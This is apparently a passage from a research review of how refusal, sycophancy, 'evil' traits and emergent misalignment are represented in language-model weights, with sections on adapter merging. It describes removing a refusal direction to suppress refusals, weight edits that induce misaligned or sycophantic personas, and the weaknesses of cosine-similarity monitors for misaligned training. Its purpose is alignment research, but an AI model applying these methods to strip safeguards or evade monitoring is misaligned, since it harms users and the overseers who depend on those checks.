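Other research starts from behaviour instead of the size of weight changes. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that one direction in a model's internal activity largely controls refusal. The direction is the average activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Removing the activity along this direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding more makes the model refuse harmless ones.

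Ma and colleagues tested in the weights whether the subspace they had estimated for safety affected refusal far more than capabilities. They took a public copy of Qwen2.5-7B with refusal already removed, subtracted its weights from the original model's, and found the strongest output direction of the difference in each layer. Removing each layer's direction from the original model raised its rate of harmful answers from 20% to 64%. Its mathematics score fell only from 80% to 79%, and its general knowledge score from 74% to 73%.

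This is good evidence that refusal can be removed with little effect on those two skills, but weaker evidence about where safety is stored. The researchers took the direction from a copy without refusal, so it was almost certain to affect refusal. In the five models they profiled, the strongest direction in the difference between model and copy was 69 to 96 times as strong as the next, as one would expect if the copies' makers had deleted a single direction.

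Refusal can also disappear without much change in that direction. Ma and colleagues examined six public copies of the same Qwen model, altered to reduce refusal. Five of them gave harmful answers to 42% to 68% of requests. Among these five, the share of the weight change that lay in the refusal subspace ranged from 0.1% to 99%. The copy with the smallest share, which its maker had retrained on examples, gave harmful answers to 63% of requests. Changes from training on medicine, finance or law also had a share of about 0.1%, so a small share does not guarantee that a weight change is harmless.

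Even refusal has more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including declining to help with crime, to give professional advice and to answer a question with missing information. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Removing one direction stopped between 0% and 74% of refusals in a mixed test, depending on the model and the direction. Removing a direction calculated from all eleven kinds together stopped 70% to 87%. The eleven kinds share a common component, but a direction calculated from only one kind may capture it poorly.

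Joad and colleagues also found that strengthening any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal. They describe this as a single control knob. However, at the strengths they tabulate, the models refused between 47% and 100% of harmless requests, and usually more than 90%, so differences between mechanisms would be hard to see. Their analysis of the activity into simpler features is better evidence for a common core. It found a small set of features active in many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few.

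Recognising harm appears to be largely separate from refusing. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction. *Minionese* describes an earlier result by Zhao and colleagues, in which some attacks suppressed refusal while the model's activity still marked the request as harmful. If so, removing the refusal direction would remove a response to harm while leaving the model able to recognise it.

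### How both results can hold

Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate directions for safety, and Ma and colleagues removed refusal through one direction per layer. These results are compatible because the two groups studied different behaviours and chose directions in different ways.

Alignment training teaches a model to refuse, but also to follow instructions, keep to a format and reason in steps, and these other lessons may account for most of the change in its weights. The leading directions of that change are those in which the weights moved furthest, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for refusal. Researchers find the refusal direction, by contrast, by comparing models or requests that differ mainly in whether the model refuses.

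Suppose alignment training changes 200 output directions in a layer by similar amounts, and only one of them triggers refusal. Mathematics training changes the other 199 and one new direction. Ponkshe and colleagues' measure averages over all the directions, so it would give an overlap of 199/200, or 0.995, and would not reveal that the refusal direction is separate from mathematics. Yet deleting that direction would stop refusals and leave mathematics intact. Deleting all 200 would also stop refusals, but it would remove nearly everything that mathematics training had added.

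Ponkshe and colleagues accept this reading. They argue that a refusal direction can be used to control one behaviour in one version of a model, but that this does not establish a subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training. Some defences assume that such a subspace exists, because they try to protect it while the model learns something else.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients from refusal examples lie in a small number of directions, and that a single general example of refusal covers nearly the same directions as a whole batch. This may be because refusals are so alike. If most of the examples teach the model to open with an apology and decline, they will push the weights in much the same way. The finding does not show that these directions are exclusive to refusal, since gradients from mathematics or ordinary conversation could lie in them too.

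The directions that matter for safety may also change during fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the subspace to which safety is sensitive stays fixed only for very small changes in the weights. As fine-tuning continues, the subspace rotates, and a direction that started at right angles to it may not stay that way. Suppose, for example, that a safety score is −(w₁ + w₁w₂)², with weights starting at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0. Its gradient there is (−0.2, −0.02), so the score is ten times as sensitive to w₁ as to w₂. If fine-tuning raises w₁ to 1, the gradient becomes (−2, −2) and the two weights matter equally. A search that measured only the starting model would have marked w₂ as nearly irrelevant to safety.

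## Weight directions for character traits and misalignment

Researchers have also looked for directions in weight space that control traits broader than refusal, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a general willingness to do harm. If moving the weights along one direction changes a trait in very different situations, the trait may be stored in its own part of the weights, or the direction may just select something that the model learned earlier and stores elsewhere.

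### Contrastive weight steering

An ordinary task vector contains everything a fine-tuning run taught, including the format, length and tone of the training answers. Contrastive weight steering tries to isolate the trait by training two models from the same base:

1. Give the model simple questions along with an instruction to show the trait, and collect its answers. Do the same with an instruction to show the opposite.
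2. Fine-tune one copy on the first set of answers and another on the second, leaving out the instructions.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's.
4. Add the difference to a model to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

If the first run changes the weights by s + t and the second by s − t, where s is the change common to both runs and t is the change due to the trait, the difference is 2t. In an invented example with three weights, sycophancy training changes them by (+0.3, +0.2, 0) and the opposite training by (+0.3, −0.2, +0.1). The difference is (0, +0.4, −0.1). The change to the first weight cancels because both runs trained the model to write short, chatty answers, and the −0.1 is due to chance variation in training.

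The second weight, which controls the trait, has a sign conflict. Averaging the two models would erase the trait, and TIES would keep one side's change. Contrastive steering instead uses the conflict as the signal for the trait. However, many conflicts between two real runs will be accidental, since even copies trained on the same task often change the same weight in opposite directions.

The method also can't remove other consistent differences between the two sets of answers. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, the direction will include length.

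### Results and side effects

The method's developers found that it changed the content of a model's answers in sycophancy tests, not just their tone. They also found that it worked better on questions unlike the training data than adding a direction to the model's activations did. They measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with ordinary task vectors and also tested mathematical ability. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 77.1% on GSM8K before any edit. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100. In the subtraction tests, the model being edited showed the trait strongly before the edit.

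| Edit | Trait before | Trait, ordinary vector | Trait, contrastive | GSM8K, ordinary vector | GSM8K, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add evil | 0.0 | 95.6 | 90.7 | 60.0% | 74.5% |
| Add hallucination | 17.0 | 94.5 | 99.1 | 76.4% | 36.1% |
| Add sycophancy | 3.6 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| Subtract evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Subtract hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 75.6% | 0.3% |
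| Subtract sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 76.7% | 77.6% |

The contrastive direction suppressed all three traits better than the ordinary vector did, and suppressing evil and sycophancy this way barely affected mathematical performance. One would expect this if the subtraction had removed weight changes that both runs shared.

Hallucination is an exception. Subtracting its direction almost eliminated invented answers but also cut the mathematics score to nearly zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%, so using a multiple-choice test alone would have missed most of the damage. The edited model may now tend to avoid giving definite answers. If so, it might still be able to do the arithmetic, and the edit would have changed a disposition needed to answer mathematics questions.

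Side effects also varied between models. Adding the sycophancy direction left Llama's mathematical ability intact but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score from 78.5% to 63.8%. Perin and colleagues chose the strongest version of each edit that kept the model's answers coherent, so a milder edit might do less harm. Even so, the results do not support a general claim that sycophancy is separate from mathematical ability.

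### Watching a training run

Developers could also use a trait direction to detect misalignment caused by training. They would compute the cosine similarity between the "evil" direction and the weight change from a new training run. A high value would suggest that the run is making the model more misaligned, even if nobody has found a question that makes it misbehave. In experiments on contrastive steering, this similarity distinguished models with emergent misalignment from models trained on control data, with a few exceptions.

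Choosing a threshold would be difficult, because harmless training can move a model in the same direction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how closely the first training step on different data matched the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely in Qwen2.5-14B. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, 0.023 for harmless chat, and 0.000003 for a random direction. A monitor that compared runs only with chance would therefore flag both datasets, and the harmless chat more strongly. The study used a different direction from the contrastive one and measured only a single training step, but it shows why a monitor needs harmless runs for comparison.

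### Personality vectors

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) used ordinary task vectors for the Big Five personality traits. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on 10,000 dialogues that showed a high or low level of one trait. They then interviewed the models with a standard questionnaire and had GPT score the answers from 1 to 5.

Applying one vector at a time gave fine control. The strength of the edit and the trait's score had a correlation above 0.9, and agreeableness could range from 1.1 to 4.9. Merging vectors for all five traits lowered the average correlation to 0.58. Choosing a common sign for each weight, as TIES does, did not help, since the correlation stayed at 0.58, while DARE raised it to 0.65. Interference may not explain the whole fall, because the merges used strengths of only 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.1 to 2 for single vectors, and a narrower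 range usually lowers a correlation.

Sun and colleagues blame the overlap between the vectors, whose cosine similarities were above 0.3. All ten runs trained the model to talk like a person with a personality, so they had much in common even when they trained opposite traits. If two vectors of equal length have a shared part and their remaining parts are at right angles to each other, a cosine of 0.3 means the shared part makes up 30% of each vector's squared length. If the remaining parts point in partly opposite directions, the shared part must be larger to give the same cosine.

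Subtracting the vectors from the original model shows how much this matters.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues' figures show that every score fell when they subtracted a low-trait vector, although they state that the trait rose, as would be expected. They note that the edited models tended to answer that an AI has no feelings, which may explain the low scores. Subtraction seems to have removed the habit of speaking as someone with a personality, along with the trait. Subtracting the low-trait model from the high-trait one, as contrastive steering does, should cancel much of that habit from the resulting vector.

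### What interpolation can show

Traits can also look related because models that have them blend well. An early example is rewarded soups, which averages the weights of models trained with different rewards. In Rame and colleagues' experiments, the averaged model scored at least as high on each reward as the same average of the separate models' scores. These experiments included averaging four models trained on different ratings of helpfulness and five trained on different measures of image captions.

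Passing this test provides little evidence about how the traits are stored. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the two rewards are −(w − 1)² and −(w + 1)². Training on the first reward raises w from 0 to 1, and training on the second lowers it from 0 to −1. Averaging the two models gives w = 0, where both rewards are −1. On either reward, the two separate models score 0 and −4, an average of −2, so the averaged model passes the test easily, even though the two rewards require opposite changes to the same weight. Successful interpolation shows that rewards change gradually between the models, which can happen whether or not the traits share weights.

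### A shared direction for misalignment

Emergent misalignment provides better evidence that a broad disposition has a common direction. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares models that became broadly misaligned after training on different narrow harmful datasets. The models' weight changes had relatively high cosine similarities, and their main directions overlapped. Interpolating between the weights of two such models produced models that were still coherent and broadly misaligned. Arturi and colleagues conclude that training on different narrow tasks changes the weights along the same set of directions.

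In Zhou and Rodolà's merges, a second misaligned adapter preserved the broad misalignment and a harmless one did not, so misaligned adapters can substitute for each other in a way that a harmless one can't. The similarity alone is weaker evidence, because it could come from a common format, as it seems to for personality vectors.

Nadaf found a similar pattern in the model's internal activity. Adapters trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports shifted the activity in much the same direction. Their shifts scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

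### Why narrow training spreads

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) shows that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and stay well behaved otherwise. Training produces this narrow solution if the loss also penalises KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Without the penalty, models learn general misalignment. The general solution reaches a lower loss, is more robust to perturbation and changes the model's predictions for pretraining text more.

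A two-weight model shows one way a general solution can be more efficient. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and an output of 1 means bad advice. The medical input is (1, 1), the financial input is (1, 0), and both weights start at zero.

| | Weights | Length of change | Medical output | Financial output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Narrow solution | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

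Training on the medical input alone always moves the two weights equally, so it reaches the general solution, which is also the shortest change that gives the right medical output. The narrow solution is about 40% longer because it must also cancel the effect on finance. Training won't reach it unless the loss penalises the change in financial advice.

In this example, the disposition spreads because the two inputs share a feature, even though a solution that treats them separately exists. Broad misalignment after narrow training therefore shows which solution training finds first, but it is weak evidence that the network cannot represent medical and financial misconduct separately.

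### Where a single direction falls short

Very different weight changes can have the same effect. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, researchers estimated a main misalignment direction from a misaligned model's internal activity. They also trained an adapter that could add only one direction to the activity at a single layer. The adapter made the model misaligned, but its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the main one. Two random directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activity typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014.

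The two directions had more similar effects later in the network, where the changes they caused in activity had a similarity of 0.42. Removing the main direction from the adapter's own output lowered misalignment by 30%, while removing it from all the activity at that layer lowered it by 76%. So the adapter contained a little of the main direction, and the rest of the network apparently converted some of the adapter's other effects into the same behaviour. A search for matching weights or directions would have missed most of this, and an alarm based on cosine similarity might have missed it too.

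Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spread easily from one topic to another but less easily from one task to another. They built harmful datasets for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained to give harmful tutoring on medicine, for example, would be more likely to misbehave as a finance tutor than as a summariser of medical texts.

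This is partly because tasks differ in how much room they leave for an answer that is both harmful and coherent. A summary leaves less room than advice does. But misalignment was usually highest when the test used the same task as the training, which this difference alone doesn't explain. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial dataset where they could set the similarity of tasks and topics exactly. If there is a general direction for misalignment, its effect depends on what the user has asked the model to do.

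### Switch or store

A weight change can produce a trait either by adding what the model needs to behave that way or by activating something already present. The argument that merging shows how values are stored holds only if the first is true. Anthropic has described a view called the persona selection model, which favours the second. On this view, a language model is like an author who can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. Fine-tuning could then change which character the model simulates without teaching it a new one.

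Perin and colleagues provide evidence for this by producing traits without fine-tuning. They prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and use the difference in average internal activity between the two as a steering direction. They then edit the weights so that a layer's typical input pushes the layer's output in that direction.

For example, suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1, its typical input is (1, −2), and the steering direction is (0.6, 0.8). The method takes the layer's strengths, 3 and 1, and gives each the sign of the matching entry in the typical input, which produces the pattern (3, −1). Each entry of the edit is a number from the steering direction times a number from this pattern. On the typical input, the pattern gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 5, so the edit adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the output, before the engineer scales the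 edit down.

An edit of this kind to some of the attention layers raised Llama's score for evil from 0 to 63 and its score for sycophancy from 4 to 95, while MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.15 points of the original. The edit provides little more than a direction for each layer and includes no examples of evil or flattering text, so most of what the model needs to write such text must already be in its other weights.

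Sun and colleagues take the same view of personality vectors, describing them as steering signals that highlight existing features. A model fine-tuned for a trait and the original model prompted to show it had similar internal activity, with cosine similarities above 0.90. This is weaker evidence, because two versions of one model often have similar activity anyway. They also found that vectors trained on English dialogue changed the personalities of Korean and Chinese versions of Llama, which fits the idea that the vectors activate traits the models can express in any language.

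### Blocking a persona during training

Nadaf tested the idea more directly by looking for the persona before any harmful training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf took the four main directions of this difference in each of four subjects. Their average overlap between subjects was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

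Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while deleting these directions from its activity at every step.

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training | 27.7% |
| Harmful training, random directions deleted | 27.5% |
| Harmful training, persona directions deleted | 0.0% |
| Persona directions added to the original model | up to 45.4% |

The harmful training evidently used a structure that was already there. Activating that structure was enough to cause misalignment in a model with no harmful training.

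Attempts to find the same structure in the weight change were much less successful. When Nadaf prevented the trained weights from changing along the persona directions, the model became about as misaligned as it did without the restriction (26.6% versus 26.7%). Other weight changes could presumably still turn the persona on indirectly. In three already trained misaligned models, only 0.3% of the weight change was along these directions, and removing that part did not reduce broad misalignment.

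In another test, Nadaf edited the weights to clear the persona directions and then added the persona back to the activations. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf searched the edited model for the persona again, about 97% of it lay in the directions the edit was meant to clear.

This evidence has important limits. Deleting the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task, so it may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser at all. The random directions may also have been a weak control, because the model probably uses them less. Nadaf started from a model that had already had instruction training, so the experiment shows that the persona existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that it came from pretraining.

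Still, the results weaken the premise that a fine-tuning difference shows where a value is stored. A disposition may combine a representation of some character, which the base model already has, with a tendency to adopt that character. The tendency is closer to a value as this field usually defines it, because a model that can portray a villain when asked doesn't necessarily have a villain's values. Task vectors can provide some evidence about the tendency, but they can't show where the model stores its knowledge of how the character behaves. Even the tendency may have no unique location, since nearly perpendicular weight changes can produce it.

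A switch also makes a value easier to change in both directions. Askin and colleagues reduced broad misalignment to nearly zero by fine-tuning on good answers for almost any of their twelve combinations, including ones unrelated to the original harmful data. This is encouraging for repairing misaligned models, but later training or a suitable prompt might select the harmful persona again if it is still available.

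### How general a good character is

Developers have found it harder to make a model generally better with a few thousand good answers than to make it generally worse with a similar number of bad ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This counts against the idea that a model has a single direction for good values that any kind of character training would strengthen.

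The persona view could explain the difference. Bad advice may clearly suggest a familiar type of character, such as a reckless or malicious adviser. An example of good behaviour fits many characters, including one that behaves well only in that situation, so training on it would probably change little else about the model.

Some character training does generalise. In the *Teaching Claude Why* experiments, Anthropic improved Claude's alignment by training it on documents about its constitution, which describes the character and principles Claude should have, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, even though neither resembled the tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient. Explaining why some actions are better than others, or describing Claude's character more fully, worked better.

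Two training runs with the same intended value could therefore produce different weight changes, one tied to a particular situation and the other affecting behavior much more broadly. Researchers who compared only the first with a mathematics vector might find little interference between the two, but perhaps only because the training had changed so little of the model's character.

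## Combining LoRA adapters

Many merged weight changes are LoRA adapters, which add a change (α/r)BA to a frozen weight matrix. A turns the layer's input into r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and α/r is a fixed scaling factor that the formulas below omit.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% as many as the matrix's 16.8 million weights. But the product BA generally changes all 16.8 million, so two adapters for the same matrix almost always change some of the same weights.

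### Merging products and merging factors

Adding the products of two adapters gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, the sum of the two weight changes. Adding the factors first gives something else:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms, called cross terms, come from neither training run. Suppose the first adapter detects harmful requests and pushes the output towards refusal, while the second detects equations and pushes it towards working step by step. The cross terms then push the model towards refusing equations and towards working through harmful requests step by step.

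Averaging the factors of two adapters also shrinks each adapter's own change. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) points out that mixing the factors in shares λ and 1 − λ gives the two changes weights of λ² and (1 − λ)² in the merged model. An equal mixture therefore keeps a quarter of each change, while averaging the changes directly would keep half.

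Averaging both LoRA factors gives each of N merged adapters a weight of 1/N² instead of 1/N, and the resulting drop in performance is easy to mistake for interference. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, each on one Wikipedia article, and merged up to 32 at a time. They made this error at first, and the merged models fell from 82% of the separate adapters' score with four articles to 62% with 32. After they corrected the scale, merges of four or more adapters kept between 95% and 101% of the score.

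The cross terms did almost no harm once the scale was corrected. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that merging the factors separately caused a larger drop, of more than 10% on average. Pulici and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that their adapters had learned to respond to the same input directions, so the cross terms mostly repeated what the adapters had in common.

Concatenation avoids cross terms. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ makes an adapter of rank 2r whose product is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

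### Signs in the factors

A second problem is that many different pairs of factors give the same weight change. The simplest example is reversing the sign of both factors.

| | B | A | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | rows (3, −1) and (6, −2) |
| Adapter 2 | (−1, −2) | (−3, 1) | rows (3, −1) and (6, −2) |
| Average of the factors | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | zero |
| Average of the products | – | – | rows (3, −1) and (6, −2) |

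The two adapters change the model identically, but every nonzero entry in their factors has a sign conflict, and averaging the factors removes the change completely.

The factors can also agree in sign when the weight changes conflict. For example, a rank-2 adapter for a single weight, with B = (1, 2) and A = (1, −1), changes the weight by 1 − 2 = −1. A second adapter with B = (2, 1) and the same A changes it by 2 − 1 = +1. The corresponding entries of the factors have the same signs, but one adapter lowers the weight and the other raises it. Sign conflicts between LoRA adapters are therefore meaningful only if researchers count them on the product BA.

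*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case, in which the factors BQ and Q⁻¹A give the same change as B and A for any invertible r × r matrix Q. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the change the same. The choice of Q has no effect while an adapter is used alone, as *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) notes, but it changes the cross terms when the adapter's factors are merged with another's.

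Rewriting every adapter in a standard form doesn't fully solve this. According to *GPart* (2026), the sign of each of the r components can still be chosen freely, so a rank-8 adapter can be written in 256 ways. In the refusal example, flipping the sign of both factors of the mathematics adapter would make the merged model less likely to refuse equations instead of more likely, even though neither adapter's own effect has changed.

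*Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes this ambiguity from the error that cross terms cause. Cross terms would make the sum wrong even if everyone wrote their factors in the same way. Because of the ambiguity, two people can merge identical adapters by the same rule and get different models.

Some published evidence on sign conflicts has this flaw, because common tools merge the factors A and B separately. Li, Yang and colleagues report that the TIES and DARE options in Hugging Face's adapter library work on the factors unless the user selects the versions marked "svd". Pulici and colleagues also ran TIES on the factors, and *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) averaged A and B separately in its simple baselines. A TIES result for LoRA adapters may therefore be poor evidence about conflicts between the weight changes themselves.

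### Why independent adapters barely overlap

Adapters for very similar tasks can look unrelated even when we compare the product of each adapter's two matrices. In *Pin Once, Swap Light*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters independently on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of mathematics word problems, and found that the cosine similarity of the weight changes was near zero. They then trained adapters with a penalty that pulled each one towards a common mathematics adapter. Similarity rose as they strengthened the penalty, while average accuracy stayed about the same. Overlap, like sign conflicts, therefore depends partly on the training method.

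LoRA's initialization explains most of the low similarity. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) describes how B starts at zero and A at random values. The gradient for A is proportional to B, so A changes slowly, and each adapter responds mainly to the r random input directions it started with.

Pulici and colleagues worked out how similar two adapters would be if they received exactly the same gradients but started from different random values of A:

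1. If A stays near its starting value, B grows in proportion to GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full matrix. The weight change is then proportional to GAᵀA.
2. AᵀA is roughly a projection onto r random directions out of the d input directions. It keeps about r/d of the squared length of G.
3. A second random projection has little in common with the first, so the two changes have a cosine of about r/d.

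For rank 8 and 4,096 inputs, that cosine is 0.002, so two adapters that learned exactly the same thing would look almost perpendicular. Among the 150 Wikipedia adapters, the cosine ranged from 0.004 to 0.013 and averaged 0.0066, so the adapters had moved slightly towards shared input directions.

Sign conflicts are uninformative here for the same reason. If the entries are normally distributed, two adapters with a cosine similarity of 0.0066 should agree in sign on 50.2% of weights. Any two adapters with separate random starts should conflict on about half of all weights, whether they learned the same behaviour, unrelated behaviours or opposite ones.

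### One habit in many perpendicular adapters

Nearly perpendicular adapters can also behave alike. Pulici and colleagues tested each adapter with its article in the prompt and again without it, so that the model had to recall the facts. They then replaced the article's own adapter with either a randomly chosen adapter trained on a different article or a merged adapter. This table shows what share of the original adapter's improvement over the base model remained after each replacement, for collections of 16 or more articles.

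| | Article in the prompt | Article withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Random adapter from another article | 82% | 2% |
| Merged adapters, three methods | 87–89% | 12–16% |
| One adapter trained on all the articles | 99% | 94% |

Each adapter learned to find answers in a supplied text and also learned some facts from its own article. The ability to find answers was largely interchangeable between adapters, although their weight changes had almost nothing in common. All the adapters used the same prompt template, so part of this ability may be familiarity with that format.

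The adapters with the most similar weights came from articles in the same field, such as law or medicine, 71% of the time, compared with 16% by chance. But for answering questions about an article, the nearest adapter from another article worked no better than a random one, with or without the article's text. The researchers tested only 30 articles, so they could have missed a fairly large benefit for recall.

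Averaging explains the merged rows of the table. In a merge of N adapters, each has a weight of 1/N. All N contribute to the shared habit, so their contributions add up, but the facts from one article come from a single adapter and stay at 1/N. With 25 adapters, the change that holds one article's facts is about a fifth as long as the sum of the other 24 changes.

A disposition such as refusal would probably also survive merging if most of the adapters had it and fade if only one did. Zhou and Rodolà's merges of misaligned adapters fit this pattern.

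### Orthogonality and interference

*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) reports that LoRA models were harder to merge than fully fine-tuned ones, even when the tasks were the same. This suggests that overlap is not the main cause of interference. If it were, LoRA adapters should merge better than fully fine-tuned models, because they overlap so little. The LoRA models were also far less aligned with one another, with each adapter extracting unrelated features from the same input. The paper hypothesizes that adapters need more alignment before merging.

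*Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) instead constrains adapters to orthogonal subspaces. This improved the average result for RoBERTa-large, a language model, under every merging method tested. One score, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, rose by up to 21%, while a different score fell by less than 3%. *LoRI* (2025) makes adapters almost orthogonal by freezing the factor A at random values. In its experiments, concatenating these adapters caused less interference than adding their factors separately, as expected if cross terms do harm.

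These results can all be correct, because perpendicular weight changes can still interfere with each other's tasks, as in Case 2 of the two-weight model. An adapter leaves the layer's output for an input x unchanged only if BAx = 0. A constraint on the subspaces will help if it makes each adapter insensitive to the other tasks' inputs, but it may do nothing if it only changes the angle between the adapters' weights.

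The image-generation study by Zhang and colleagues, in which people saw almost no benefit from strict orthogonality, also included automatic measures. Images from the different merging methods had content similarity scores above 0.91, so they depicted much the same things. Plain addition had the best image quality on all five measures, and orthogonal merging was only slightly better than random dropping.

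Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions between adapters may sometimes improve an image. But dropping 90% of the output of an adapter used on its own also lowered image quality.

### Composing skills

Solving problems that need two skills at once is a harder test of a merged model than keeping each skill intact. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) concatenated a mathematics adapter and a code adapter, chose the best weight for each, and used the result to solve difficult word problems by writing programs. On average, this method beat other merging methods by 43% and training on mixed data by 12%.

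Adding adapters without choosing weights for them gives weaker results. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) tested word problems with very large numbers, which also call for a program.

| | Correct answers | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics adapter | 11.8% | 562 |
| Code adapter | 8.0% | 159 |
| Both, by task arithmetic | 11.9% | 232 |
| One adapter trained on both | 13.5% | 413 |

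Adding the code adapter to the mathematics adapter cut the number of invalid programs by more than half, so the merged model kept much of the ability to write valid code. But this hardly raised its accuracy.

*LatentSkill* (2026) reports a clearer gain for an agent doing simulated household tasks. An adapter for the "look" skill succeeded in 21 of 31 tasks. Merging it with an adapter for the "pick" skill raised this to 25, including all of the original 21. The two adapters shared some general instructions, which simple addition would have doubled, so the best method added the shared part only once.

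Merging can also damage skills the model had before any adapter was added. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one after another. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a coding test, but changed by about one point on a harder mathematics test. Task arithmetic at half strength kept GSM8K accuracy within one standard error of the original, which suggests much of the loss came from the size of the combined change.

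The paper also reports a merge that included a defective adapter, where the loss on GSM8K doubled to 21.7 points. Anyone who hadn't tested each adapter separately would have blamed the extra loss on interference.

### Safety adapters in a merge

There is little direct evidence about what happens to refusal when people merge a safety adapter with harmless skill adapters. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from a simulator and pilot runs for averaging five adapters. The safety adapter kept 58% of its benefit, less than the adapters for code (64%), mathematics (71%), science (79%) and following instructions (80%). The researchers present these figures as an illustration of the order they expect, so we can't conclude from them that safety is unusually fragile.

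*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) tested a narrower case, merging a safety adapter into a user's task adapter after removing the parts of the safety adapter that interfere with the task adapter's subspace. The merged model had a harmfulness score of 8.4 and a task accuracy of 77.5%. With SafeLoRA, which projects the task adapter instead, harmfulness was 18.0 and accuracy was 63.3%. Some general merging methods, from a group that included task arithmetic and TIES, made the model slightly less harmful but reduced accuracy more.

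Most of the safety adapter's effect therefore survived without the parts that overlapped with the task. This is some evidence that safety and the task can work through different directions. However, the test was fairly easy, because the researchers had trained the task adapter in a way that limited how much harmful behaviour it learned, so the safety adapter had less to correct.

Merging can also bring out a disposition that the base model already had. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that merged models could start including reasoning traces in their answers, and attributed this to conflicts in the final layers, within a subspace that pretrained models already have. If refusal depends on a similar mechanism, merging adapters trained without safety data could change how a model refuses, and testing each adapter separately might not reveal the change.

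## Unlearning and training that keeps functions apart

Unlearning is a more direct test than merging of whether two behaviours can be separated. It tries to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour from a trained model while keeping the rest. Researchers then measure whether the target is gone, what else the model lost, and how quickly the target returns if training continues.

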